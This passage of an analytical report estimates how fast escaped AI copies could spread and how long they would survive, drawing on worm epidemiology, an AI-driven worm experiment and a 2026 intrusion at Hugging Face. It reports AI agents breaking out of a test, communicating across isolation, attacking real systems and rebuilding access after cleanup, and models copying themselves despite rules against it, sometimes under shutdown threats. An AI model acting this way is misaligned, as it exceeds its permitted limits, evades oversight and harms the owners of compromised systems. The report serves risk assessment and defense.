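| 33% | GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | About 96 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 6% | Claude Opus 4 | 2 to 3 | About 9 hours |

Opus 4.6 succeeded about two and a half times as often as GPT-5.4, but compounding turns this into almost 140 times as many copies.

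The time per attempt has an even larger effect. With an 81% success rate, attempts of 60 minutes would give about 1,200 copies after 12 hours, and attempts of 30 minutes would give about 1.5 million. Both times are within the range that Air and colleagues reported, so 13,000 is only a rough figure even for laboratory conditions. The 81% also leaves out the runs in which Opus refused, and counting those as failures would cut the 13,000 to about 6,000.

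### What the simulator assumes

The formula assumes that the number of targets is unlimited, that copies spend no time looking for targets, and that nobody removes copies.

The estimate of 13,000 agents after 12 hours also assumes that every copy is as good at copying as the original, but Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time. If one Opus agent installed Qwen in 81% of its attempts, and each Qwen copy succeeded in 19% of its own, there would be about 66 agents after 12 hours. The larger number applies only to a model that can install itself as easily as Opus installed Qwen.

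The formula also assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. According to The Decoder, Palisade expects that hardened defences would stop most real attempts immediately. That would lower the success rate, but an AI that fails within a minute can move on to another target straight away, provided it has one and the failure didn't alert anyone.

The formula gives an average, and the actual number of copies may be much higher or lower. At a 6% success rate, there is a 37% chance that the original's first 16 attempts all fail, leaving only the original after 12 hours. At 33%, there is a 30% chance that the first three attempts all fail. In that case, the expected number of copies after 12 hours falls from 96 to about 41, because growth starts three rounds late. Rohloff and Basar, who studied the mathematics of computer worms, point out that worm spread is random even when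 researchers describe it with smooth equations, so two worms with similar properties can spread at different overall rates.

Chance matters less once there are many copies. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) simulated the same worm 100 times in a population of a million computers. At any given time, the highest and lowest numbers of infected computers across the runs differed by no more than 0.227% of the population. But the simulated worm started on ten computers, and almost all of its early attempts succeeded because nearly every computer was vulnerable. An AI that starts as one copy and usually fails to copy itself would be much less predictable at first.

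### Adding removal

The number of copies grows only if new ones appear faster than people shut down existing ones. Suppose each copy makes new ones at an average rate of b per day, and people shut down a fraction d of the running copies each day. After t days, one copy will have become e^((b − d)t) copies on average.

Zhou and Freeman expect a slower doubling time. If it is three days, for example, and nobody removes any copies, one copy becomes about 645 in 28 days. In that case b is about 0.23, so a copy makes a new one about every 4.3 days. If copies last ten days on average, d is 0.1 and only about 39 are running on day 28. If they last four days on average, most are gone before they make a new copy, and the population shrinks.

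These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. "Days" could also mean two days or five, which would change the outcome a lot. The table shows the average number of copies after 28 days, starting from one copy.

| Doubling time without removal | Nobody removes copies | Copies last ten days | Copies last four days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | About 16,000 | About 1,000 | About 15 |
| Three days | About 645 | About 39 | Shrinks |
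| Five days | About 49 | About 3 | Shrinks |

To keep a population growing, copies must survive for an average of more than about 1.44 times the doubling time. That is the 4.3 days above for a doubling time of three days, and about 76 minutes for the simulator's 53 minutes. Defenders would have to bring the average survival time down to that level to stop the growth, so a clean-up effort that would easily stop a slow replicator could fail against a fast one.

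Outcomes vary widely around the average of 39 copies. If copies are made and lost at random at these rates, there is about a 43% chance that none are left on day 28. When some do survive, the average is about 68. Most of the risk of dying out comes at the very beginning, when there are few copies. An AI that started with five copies on separate machines would have less than a 2% chance of losing them all.

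### The limit set by suitable machines

Copies also stop multiplying when they run out of machines. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this with the logistic equation, which biologists use for epidemics:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of new machines that each infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. While a is close to zero, the last factor is close to one and growth is exponential. When half the machines are infected, half of the targets a copy finds are already infected, so each copy spreads at half its original speed.

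Early growth is therefore a poor predictor of the final number of copies. The next table compares a world with 1,000 suitable machines to one with a million, keeping the three-day doubling time and assuming no copies are removed.

| Day | Copies if 1,000 machines are suitable | Copies if a million are suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31 | 32 |
| 28 | About 390 | About 645 |
| 60 | 999 | About 512,000 |

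Counting the copies on day 15 wouldn't show which scenario was happening, but by day 60 one population is about 500 times as large as the other.

The comparison is somewhat artificial because it uses the same early speed, K, for both. Staniford and colleagues found that the time a worm needs to fill the available machines depends on K and not on how many machines there are. But at least for a worm that tries addresses at random, K depends on how common vulnerable machines are. If they are rare, copies take longer to find each one, so scarcity slows the spread as well as limiting the total number of copies.

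Removing infections and having fewer vulnerable machines also work together to limit growth. Zou and colleagues describe a classic epidemic model in which the number of infectious machines rises only while the number of vulnerable ones stays above a threshold. The threshold is the rate at which people remove infections divided by the rate at which infections spread. If the number of vulnerable machines starts below it, there is no outbreak. Defenders can thus stop an outbreak by cleaning infected machines faster or by protecting enough of the vulnerable machines it hasn't reached, without having to protect them all.

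After the peak, the number of copies depends on whether cleaned machines can be infected again. Zou and colleagues assume that they usually can't, because their owners have repaired the flaw that the worm used. This assumption is weaker for an AI that can look for a different flaw. If cleaned machines could be reinfected immediately, a replicator with a three-day doubling time and a ten-day average lifetime would level off at about 57% of all suitable machines. If cleaning made machines immune, the replicator would eventually die out.

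### How fast Code Red and Slammer spread

Researchers have measured how fast ordinary worms spread. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, as Moore, Shannon and claffy found in *Code-Red*, a study of traffic reaching unused internet addresses. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 computers a minute. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software for which Microsoft had released a patch 23 days earlier.

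A version released a week earlier had spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy try the same list of addresses, so most copies kept reaching computers that were already infected or not vulnerable. Copies of one AI started from the same prompt might also target the same machines, in which case the simple formula would overestimate their growth.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server initially found about 1.8 others an hour, which implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes. The two estimates differ a lot, even though Code Red left plenty of data. Both are shorter than the 53-minute doubling time in Palisade's simulator, but not by much.

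Slammer spread far faster, infecting more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes on January 25, 2003. The same group's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, gives an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were using up the network capacity they needed to spread. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could.

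Slammer spread faster than Code Red but seems to have infected fewer computers. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000, though they say the true number was certainly higher. Slammer's search method made it fast, but the number of computers with the flaw limited how many it could infect.

Researchers have also disagreed about what share of vulnerable servers Code Red infected, even though they had data on most of its growth. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to the July data and concluded that the worm had come close to infecting every vulnerable server before it stopped. Zou and colleagues fitted a model that included human countermeasures and network congestion, and concluded that the worm had infected only about 60% of vulnerable servers by 19:00 UTC.

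Zou and colleagues' model explains why the worm's activity fell during the last hours of the day, which the logistic equation can't. But it has more adjustable parameters, and they chose the values after the event to match the data. They acknowledge that predicting a future worm would require a way to estimate those values beforehand.

Part of their evidence for countermeasures is that more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected computers had gone quiet before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. This may overstate how many people had intervened. Moore and colleagues report that most computers went quiet in the last hour, and they attribute this to the programmed stop. A computer that the monitors last saw at 23:30 could still have been infected.

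Code Red spread again on August 1, reaching about 275,000 internet addresses that day. Staniford and colleagues estimated the new rate at about 0.7 servers an hour and inferred that owners had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the originally infected computers every day and found that only about 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. Even the number of machines vulnerable at the time is therefore hard to infer reliably from the speed of an outbreak.

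Counting infections directly is hard too. Between August 2 and August 16, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but no more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. They attribute much of the difference to internet providers giving the same computer a new address from time to time. Anyone who estimated the growth of AI copies by counting addresses could also count the same computer more than once.

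### Why worms are a poor guide to AI

The Slammer worm fit in a single message of 404 bytes, and Code Red was about 4,000 bytes. The Qwen3.5-122B file that Air and colleagues' agents moved is about 300 million times the size of Slammer and 30 million times the size of Code Red. Sending that file at one gigabit per second takes 16 minutes. In that time, a computer infected with Slammer could have tried almost four million addresses at the average rate early in the outbreak.

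The copying would also create heavy network traffic. In the last 45-minute round of Palisade's 12-hour scenario, about 6,000 new copies appear. At 119 gigabytes each, they would require about 700 terabytes of transfers, averaging about two terabits a second. The internet could carry this if the machines were widely spread, but copies sharing a connection would slow one another down, as Slammer's did. A smaller model would reduce this problem.

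Ordinary worms also don't have to work out how to attack each machine. Code Red sent the same attack to every address, so it lost very little time on a miss. Zou and colleagues calculate that it needed more than 4,000 tries on average to find a server running the right software, if fewer than a million such servers were online. An AI that spent 45 minutes on each of 4,000 machines would need 125 days. It would presumably discard most machines much sooner, but each serious attempt would still require long reasoning, many commands and a large transfer.

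Code Red also didn't need an expensive chip, and it ran on the many computers that had one common web server program. Moore and colleagues found that most of the infected computers they could classify had home or small-business connections, and that the number of active infections rose in the morning and fell in the evening as people switched their computers off. If an AI ran on home computers, the number of running copies might rise and fall in the same way. An AI that needed data-centre chips would have fewer machines to run on, but those machines usually stay on.

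Some differences favour the AI. It might look for other flaws when owners repair one, and it might choose the machines most useful to it, whereas Code Red tried addresses at random.

Another reason not to treat Code Red and Slammer as typical is that people still study them because they spread so far. Zou and colleagues write that new viruses and worms appeared almost every day but few spread widely, because people cleaned and patched computers faster than most of the malware could spread. An escaped AI could likewise make a few copies and then die out.

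The worms show that software can spread across the world faster than people can respond, but not how fast an AI would spread. Code Red's doubling time is similar to the simulator's largely by coincidence. Code Red had to find its targets, whereas in the simulator the AI already knows where they are.

### The time needed to find a machine

Adding search time to the formula changes the result more than any plausible improvement in copying. The table uses the simulator's 81% success rate and 45 minutes per attempt, but adds time to find a target before each attempt.

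| Search time per attempt | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| None | About 13,000 |
| 15 minutes | About 1,200 |
| 1 hour | About 58 |
| 6 hours | About 3 |
| 1 day | About 1 |

If the search takes a day, cutting the copying time from 45 minutes to 30 barely changes the doubling time. Raising the success rate from 33% to 81% cuts the doubling time from about 60 hours to 29, but shortening the search to an hour, with the success rate still at 33%, cuts it to about four hours.

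Nobody has measured this search time outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues gave their agents the name of each target, and the worm in the Anthropic study had only seven other machines to find.

The search might be shorter than these examples suggest if copies look for new targets while they transfer files, or if they share what they find. Search times would also vary between copies because suitable chips tend to be grouped together. An AI might search for weeks and then reach hundreds of machines belonging to one organisation. Growth would then come in jumps, and a doubling time calculated from the quiet weeks would be far too long.

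Search time also determines how long copies have to last for their number to grow. If each attempt requires a day of searching and succeeds 33% of the time, the number of copies doubles about every two and a half days if none are shut down. If some are shut down, the number grows only if the average copy runs for more than about three and a half days.

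## Whether copies would last for weeks

*AI 2027* leaves open how an escaped Agent-2 would fare over the following weeks. That depends on whether its copies keep working without human help, whether defenders find any of them, and whether those defenders then remove them all. In a laboratory, an AI-driven worm kept spreading for seven days on a network where nobody tried to stop it. On real networks, half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigates go unnoticed for two weeks or more, but a copy that occupied expensive chips would probably attract attention sooner than most intruders.

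### Seven days without help

The best evidence on whether copies keep working comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the June 2026 study led by the University of Toronto. The researchers tested an AI-driven worm on a network of 33 virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) set up as servers, office workstations and small internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip, and it started with no knowledge of the network. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time.

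On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). In two runs, the chain of copies reached a seventh generation. The paper gives the share of machines taken over as 73.8% of the network, but that figure appears to be 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm correctly identified.

The worm gained full control of a machine in 44% of its attempts, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the attack code it wrote. Once it had control, it started a copy 88% of the time. That is higher than most of Palisade's results, but the researchers had given the model ready-made tools for the main copying steps because it kept making errors in them. Palisade's models had to work out those steps themselves.

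The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected almost every vulnerable computer on the internet in ten minutes. The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, averaging about 3.3 machines a day, and then slowed as the remaining machines became harder to break into. If every new copy had infected machines as fast as the first, growth would have sped up. One possible reason it didn't is that all the copies shared a pool of chips that did not grow with them, so more copies did not mean more computing power.

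Removal would be more effective if a worm added the same number of machines each day. If it added 3.3 a day and each copy lasted 14 days on average, the number of copies would level off at about 46. If each copy lasted two days on average, the number would level off at about seven.

### What the copies depended on

The researchers gave every machine at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. They installed no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection software, and every machine could reach every other one, which they describe as a worst case. Nobody removed any copies, so the copies only had to avoid breaking down to last for a week.

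Most of the copies also did not have to run a model themselves, which is the hardest part. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a suitable chip. A copy on any of the other 28 consisted of scaffolding and a prompt, and sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. Even if the worm captured all five machines with chips, about 15 of its 20 copies contained only the agent's software, not an AI model.

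In the main experiment, the five machines didn't run the model either. The researchers had 30 chips and wanted to run several experiments at once, so they served every copy from a shared pool that they maintained themselves. In a separate test, the worm successfully set up the model on a machine with its own chip in 69% of 32 attempts.

The experiment therefore shows that an agent's software can keep spreading for a week without human direction while someone else keeps its model running. It is weaker evidence about copies that have to run their own models. *RepliBench* found that keeping access to new machines was among the models' weaker skills, and Palisade's copies became less likely to produce a successor at each stage. The Toronto figures are also cumulative, so they show how many machines a copy had started on but not how long each copy kept working.

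The researchers also set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. With access to published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A worm that can use newly published flaws might persist even as owners fix the old ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the Toronto experiment, a July 2026 incident involved defenders. OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test would score them.

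Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. The table combines dates from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI shuts down an internal service that agents had compromised |
| 8 | Agents in a new round of tests reach the internet through a different flaw |
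| 9 | Hugging Face's record of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 | Agents run commands inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an intrusion |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all use of the model mainly responsible |

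OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private collections of code. They got from one of those systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

No model copied its weights out, as far as OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have reported. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's systems remotely. The agents took data, including a 731-megabyte private file, but a one-terabyte model would be about 1,400 times as large. Their footholds at Hugging Face therefore depended on models that OpenAI could switch off, whereas a copy running on its own weights elsewhere would not.

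Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to sort serious warnings from routine ones, and several of these warnings together revealed the intrusion. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had first run commands on its systems on Saturday, July 11, so detection probably took two to four days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

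To contain the attack, Hugging Face repaired the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen login details. It also used AI agents to analyse the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried, which other companies host, refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the same open-weight model that had directed the worm in Anthropic's tests, and ran it on its own machines.

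OpenAI took longer to notice. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on July 19 concerned other activity inside OpenAI, and investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day, 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

It isn't clear how much the defenders did to end the attack. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on July 12, but METR does not know why they stopped. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's forensic account, in which the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed off a path. If the runs had continued, the attack might have lasted longer.

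Hugging Face may also have been better prepared than most organisations. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, suggests that Hugging Face's use of AI for defence may have made the agents easier to detect. It warns that similar intrusions elsewhere could easily have done more damage.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

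Air and colleagues took their median detection time of 10 days from Mandiant's 2024 report, and the median has since risen. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the increase to a group of intruders who stay undetected for longer.

The median differs greatly between kinds of intruder. It was 122 days for spies and, measured separately, also 122 days for North Korean IT workers. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, it came from outside.

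If copying alone would double the number of AI copies every three days, copies would need to last an average of 4.3 days for the population to grow. A typical lifespan of 14 days would be well above that threshold, while the two to four days that Hugging Face probably took would be just below it. Whether the population grew or shrank could therefore depend on whether its hosts were more like Hugging Face or more like Mandiant's typical client.

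Developers can be slow to notice too. In late July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the earliest dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to discover it. The organisations may have noticed sooner.

None of these figures was measured on AI copies. Criminals who demand a ransom eventually reveal themselves, which shortens the median. An AI that wanted its copies to survive would want them to stay, as spies do, so the 122 days may be the better comparison. But a spy can copy a few documents and then do very little for weeks, while an AI copy needs a powerful chip whenever it thinks, and the chip's owner may want to use the chip for something else.

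There seem to be no public figures on how quickly owners notice that someone else is using their AI chips. Those figures would be more useful than another year of general intrusion statistics for predicting how long copies would last.

### Whether finding some copies leads to the rest

Even a company that owns the machines can find a complete clean-up hard, as OpenAI did in July. On July 5 its staff took the compromised service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked the flaws they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents began using a different flaw in the same software to reach the internet.

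A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material left over from the earlier activity.

Even the models took some time to track down. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down everything using the model family mainly responsible. On July 29 they shut down one more version, which had seen little use. OpenAI was searching its own machines for its own models, whereas responders looking for copies on other people's servers would have no inventory to work from and would need the owners' permission to search.

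Defenders would have some advantages, though. Copies of one AI are likely to behave similarly, so studying one can help defenders find others. The Toronto worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, but the researchers had deliberately omitted features that would make it harder to detect or remove. They warn that a real attacker might include them.

Victims can also help each other by sharing what they find. OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files on July 20 and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the same outside account that the agents had used to store files. Within a day, the two companies knew they were investigating the same attack. This kind of cooperation gets harder as the number of victims grows, especially if many don't know they are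 victims.

### A worm that outlived its fix

Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from late 2008, is an example of a stalled clean-up. The month before it appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm used. A year later, in October 2009, more than seven million internet addresses still showed signs of infection, according to eWeek.

Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed the Conficker Working Group to fight the worm. Infected computers contacted a changing list of web addresses for instructions, and the group tried to keep the worm's creators from using those addresses. A later version spread the addresses across 103 country-code domains, such as .fr for France, so the group had to deal with many national registries and their local laws. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN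 (2010), which coordinates the internet's naming system.

That effort largely worked. According to SecurityWeek, a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that the group had reduced the threat, mainly by stopping the worm's author from using it. But *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after defenders had taken over its control channel and long after its authors had abandoned it.

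Asghari and colleagues compared how quickly countries removed the worm and found that national centres set up to fight such infections had made no visible difference. Owners seemed to remove the worm even more slowly than they replaced computers running Windows XP. Some internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller wasn't worth acting against.

Patching the original flaw wasn't enough to stop Conficker, because the worm had other ways to spread. By about 2012, most infections came through weak or stolen passwords, according to Microsoft figures reported by Dark Reading. Among infected computers running Windows XP, 88% were infected that way and 12% through a software flaw.

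Defenders made Conficker mostly harmless without removing it. They cut it off from its authors, whose instructions it needed to do anything new. An AI copy with its own weights makes its own decisions, so cutting it off from its creator would not disarm it. Copies that contain only an agent's scaffolding are more like Conficker, because they can do nothing once they lose access to a model. Most of the copies in the Toronto experiment were of this kind, and shutting down the machines that served the model would have stopped them all.

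### Machines whose owners would miss them

Conficker lasted so long partly because it used so little of its hosts' computing resources. It ran on ordinary computers alongside their other programs, and many owners never had a reason to look for it. A capable AI model would use far more of a host's resources.

In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B left only about a quarter of its two chips' memory free. If the chips' owner tried to run a job that needed more than that, the job would fail, and somebody would want to know why. People who use data-centre chips often share them, wait in line for them or pay for them by the hour, so they have more reason to notice that a chip is in use than the owner of an old Windows computer had to notice Conficker.

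Because few machines could run a capable AI, defenders would also have fewer places to search. Cloud companies own many of these machines and could check large numbers of them at once. By contrast, the people who fought Conficker had to reach millions of households and small offices, most of which had no technical staff.

Some owners don't watch their servers closely, however, and a server that a research group has stopped using might sit unattended for months. Smaller models would also be easier to overlook because they leave more of the machine free. Qwen3.6-27B already needs only one chip.

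A copy would generally last longest on the machines least able to run it, and household devices are the extreme case. A program on a TV box might last as long as Conficker did on old computers, until the owner threw the box away. But in Zhou and Freeman's test, even a fairly small model ran very slowly on such boxes.

That trade-off makes it unlikely that copies of today's most capable models would survive unnoticed in large numbers for weeks. It gives less reason to doubt the survival of small models, which are improving quickly, or of a highly capable AI that needed only a few copies. A dozen machines with inattentive owners would be enough for such an AI, and those copies might keep running even if 95% of a larger population were removed.

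### Whether anyone is ready to respond

In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran tabletop exercises in which participants talked through how they would respond, with little time, to an imagined loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that existing monitoring and response were well behind what current and near-future models could do.

Tabletop exercises are good at revealing gaps in plans, such as uncertainty about who has the authority to shut something down, but they can't measure how long a real clean-up would take. These exercises were also set at an imaginary AI company, where one organisation controls the machines. Responding to copies spread across many owners and countries would involve more people and probably take longer.

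The events of July 2026 partly support the institute's conclusion. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June but didn't recognise how serious they were. Hugging Face responded much faster, using monitoring it already had, so the agents were detectable. In its commentary, the institute found that the July incidents and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute shared three conditions. The companies or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

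The institute has also tried to give responders a common scale. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) rank incidents from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where people's means of controlling an AI have fundamentally failed. The institute placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and several signs suggested a loss of control. A shared scale could save time in a crisis if companies and governments agreed beforehand on what to do at each level.

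In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the US research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues urge governments to improve the protection of model weights, among other measures. That would help most before an escape. Once copies were running elsewhere, their survival would depend on how quickly the servers' owners could find and remove them.

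### From seven days to several weeks

Seven days is long enough to show that an AI-driven worm doesn't need constant human help. Over 15 runs, the Toronto worm recovered from failed attempts, moved on to other machines and made copies that made further copies. This is good evidence that such a system wouldn't always get stuck within hours.

A week is too short to reveal slow losses, however. If each copy had a 5% chance of failing on any given day, about 70% would still be working after a week but only 24% after four weeks. New copies could replace the ones that failed, but only if the worm could still find machines to break into. Small differences in reliability could decide whether a population survived for a month, even if they hardly affected the results of a seven-day test.

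Over several weeks, owners also install updates, restart machines and replace login details, often for reasons unrelated to an intruder. Security companies would study the copies they had found and tell their customers what to look for. The Toronto worm faced none of this. On the internet, though, it would have far more than 33 machines to try, and new flaws would become public every week.

The Toronto researchers point out that their worm's slowness gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, and they expect that advantage to shrink as models and chips improve. A more informative experiment would still use a contained network, but it would run for a month with sparse targets, ordinary maintenance and a team of defenders, and the copies would have to run their own models on the machines they captured. Until someone does that, forecasts of how long copies would last on the open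 internet have to rely on comparisons with worms that needed no special hardware and with intruders who didn't need to run a model.

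## Whether an AI would try without being told to

Models have sometimes copied themselves without being asked, but so far only in tests that gave them a reason to. In the real break-ins of 2026, AI agents went far beyond their limits to finish tasks people had set. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account of those break-ins describes a model copying its own weights.

Most replication tests tell the model to replicate, so they can't show whether it would try on its own. The AI Security Institute says that even a perfect score on its own benchmark wouldn't show that a model would attempt replication spontaneously. Evidence of that has to come from tests that leave replication out of the instructions and from unplanned incidents.

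### Why a task might lead to copying

The main argument for expecting an AI to try to copy itself unprompted is that copies are useful for almost any goal. Air and colleagues cite *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, for this argument. An agent with a long task does better the longer it keeps running, the more resources it controls, and the less likely anyone is to shut it down. That holds whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices, so the argument doesn't assume that the AI fears death. Researchers call aims like staying in operation and gaining resources instrumental, because the agent pursues them to achieve something else.

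Air and colleagues add that companies are training models to work alone on ever longer tasks, which might reward self-preservation. A copy is also more useful on a longer task. If setting up a copy takes an hour and the work divides evenly, a single copy would be ready too late to help with a one-hour task but would cut a 40-hour task to about 21 hours.

The argument that an AI would copy itself because copying helps with most goals applies to an ideal planner, and a trained model may be nothing like one. Training strengthens behaviour that earned a reward. If copying never earned one, training hasn't taught the model to seek it, however useful it would be. Similarly, robbing a bank would help with most people's plans, but few people consider it. Copying also has drawbacks. It takes time, may attract attention, and produces a second agent that could interfere with the first.

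Defenders of the argument can reply that the model doesn't need to want copies of itself to make them. A capable agent works out steps it never practised, and it could work out that a copy would help just as it works out that it needs a missing program. Long tasks reward a general habit of getting past obstacles, and a shutdown or a shortage of computing power is an obstacle. If this reply is right, the most important factor is how firmly the model keeps to its limits while it pursues a task.

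If the objection is right, AIs will rarely copy themselves unprompted unless training happens to reward it. If the reply is right, they will do so wherever copying would obviously help and the limits are weak.

### When copying is the obvious way to do the job

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 model variants without asking any of them to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster (a group of machines that share work) and had permission to manage the cluster. In one test, requests piled up and responses slowed. The agent had instructions to take "appropriate measures" to bring its load back to a healthy level. The usual measure is to start more copies of the service, which in this test meant more copies of the agent.

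The researchers counted three running instances as enough and ran each of the 21 variants ten times. Fourteen variants exceeded three instances at least once, and seven did so in at least half of their runs. The paper describes more than half of the agents as showing "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication", which is strong wording for a group that includes variants that exceeded three only once.

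The excess was often small. Qwen2.5-72B overshot in every run but averaged 6.6 copies per run, compared with two for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions didn't say that three instances were enough, and a human engineer might also add a few spares. Rare large excesses could matter more than frequent small ones. GPT-4o overshot in only one of its ten runs, but it created 38 copies in total, so that run must have produced at least 11.

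A variation on this test gives better evidence of models' propensity to copy themselves. The researchers told four models that they were not permitted to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. In another version, they also said that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The table shows in how many of ten runs each model copied itself.

| Model | No restriction | Resources forbidden | Resources forbidden, with a threat of shutdown |
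|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 | 9 | 9 |

According to the paper's text, the Claude models stopped copying altogether, but its results show Sonnet 4 copying itself in every run. Breaking a rule is better evidence that a model is inclined to copy itself than making a few extra copies. Still, the instructions conflicted, because the agents had to relieve an overload without using anything.

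The threat of shutdown made little difference, as o4-mini copied itself in only one more run than before and the other three models copied themselves exactly as often. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see in o4-mini a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake".

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each overshot in two fewer runs out of ten when they reasoned before acting. That difference could easily be chance. But in one run the researchers examined, Qwen3-8B stopped to check whether its new copy was working before it made more, and a habit of checking would plausibly reduce needless copying.

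### When something keeps shutting the agent down

In another test, Zhang and colleagues told the agent to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down the service's instances. Eleven of the 21 variants at least once made more copies than they needed.

Claude Sonnet 4 never overshot in the overload test, but it did so in nine of ten runs here. Qwen2.5-72B overshot in ten runs of the overload test and in none here. A company therefore can't measure a model's propensity to copy itself in one situation and assume the result holds in others.

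The researchers scored an agent as completing the task if it set up a separate group of copies that the shutdowns wouldn't reach. They describe the agents as trying to escape termination, but an agent that succeeded was doing what its instructions required, so its success is weak evidence that it wanted to survive.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable replacement, saw that the original service was still shrinking, and set up another replacement. This looks more like confusion about whether the job was finished than a drive to multiply.

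Their report gives the same figures for the same 21 variants as Zhang and colleagues do, so it does not independently confirm those results. An earlier edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), also describes the overload test. All three publications come from Shanghai AI Laboratory and together cover two tests, on models from 2024 and 2025.

The copies also stayed inside a cluster that the agents had permission to manage. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents copied only their software and settings, while the models themselves kept running on their companies' servers. These tests are fairly good evidence that a model will copy itself unasked when that is an ordinary way to do its job, but breaking into someone else's machine to do it would be a much bigger step.

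### Protecting themselves and each other

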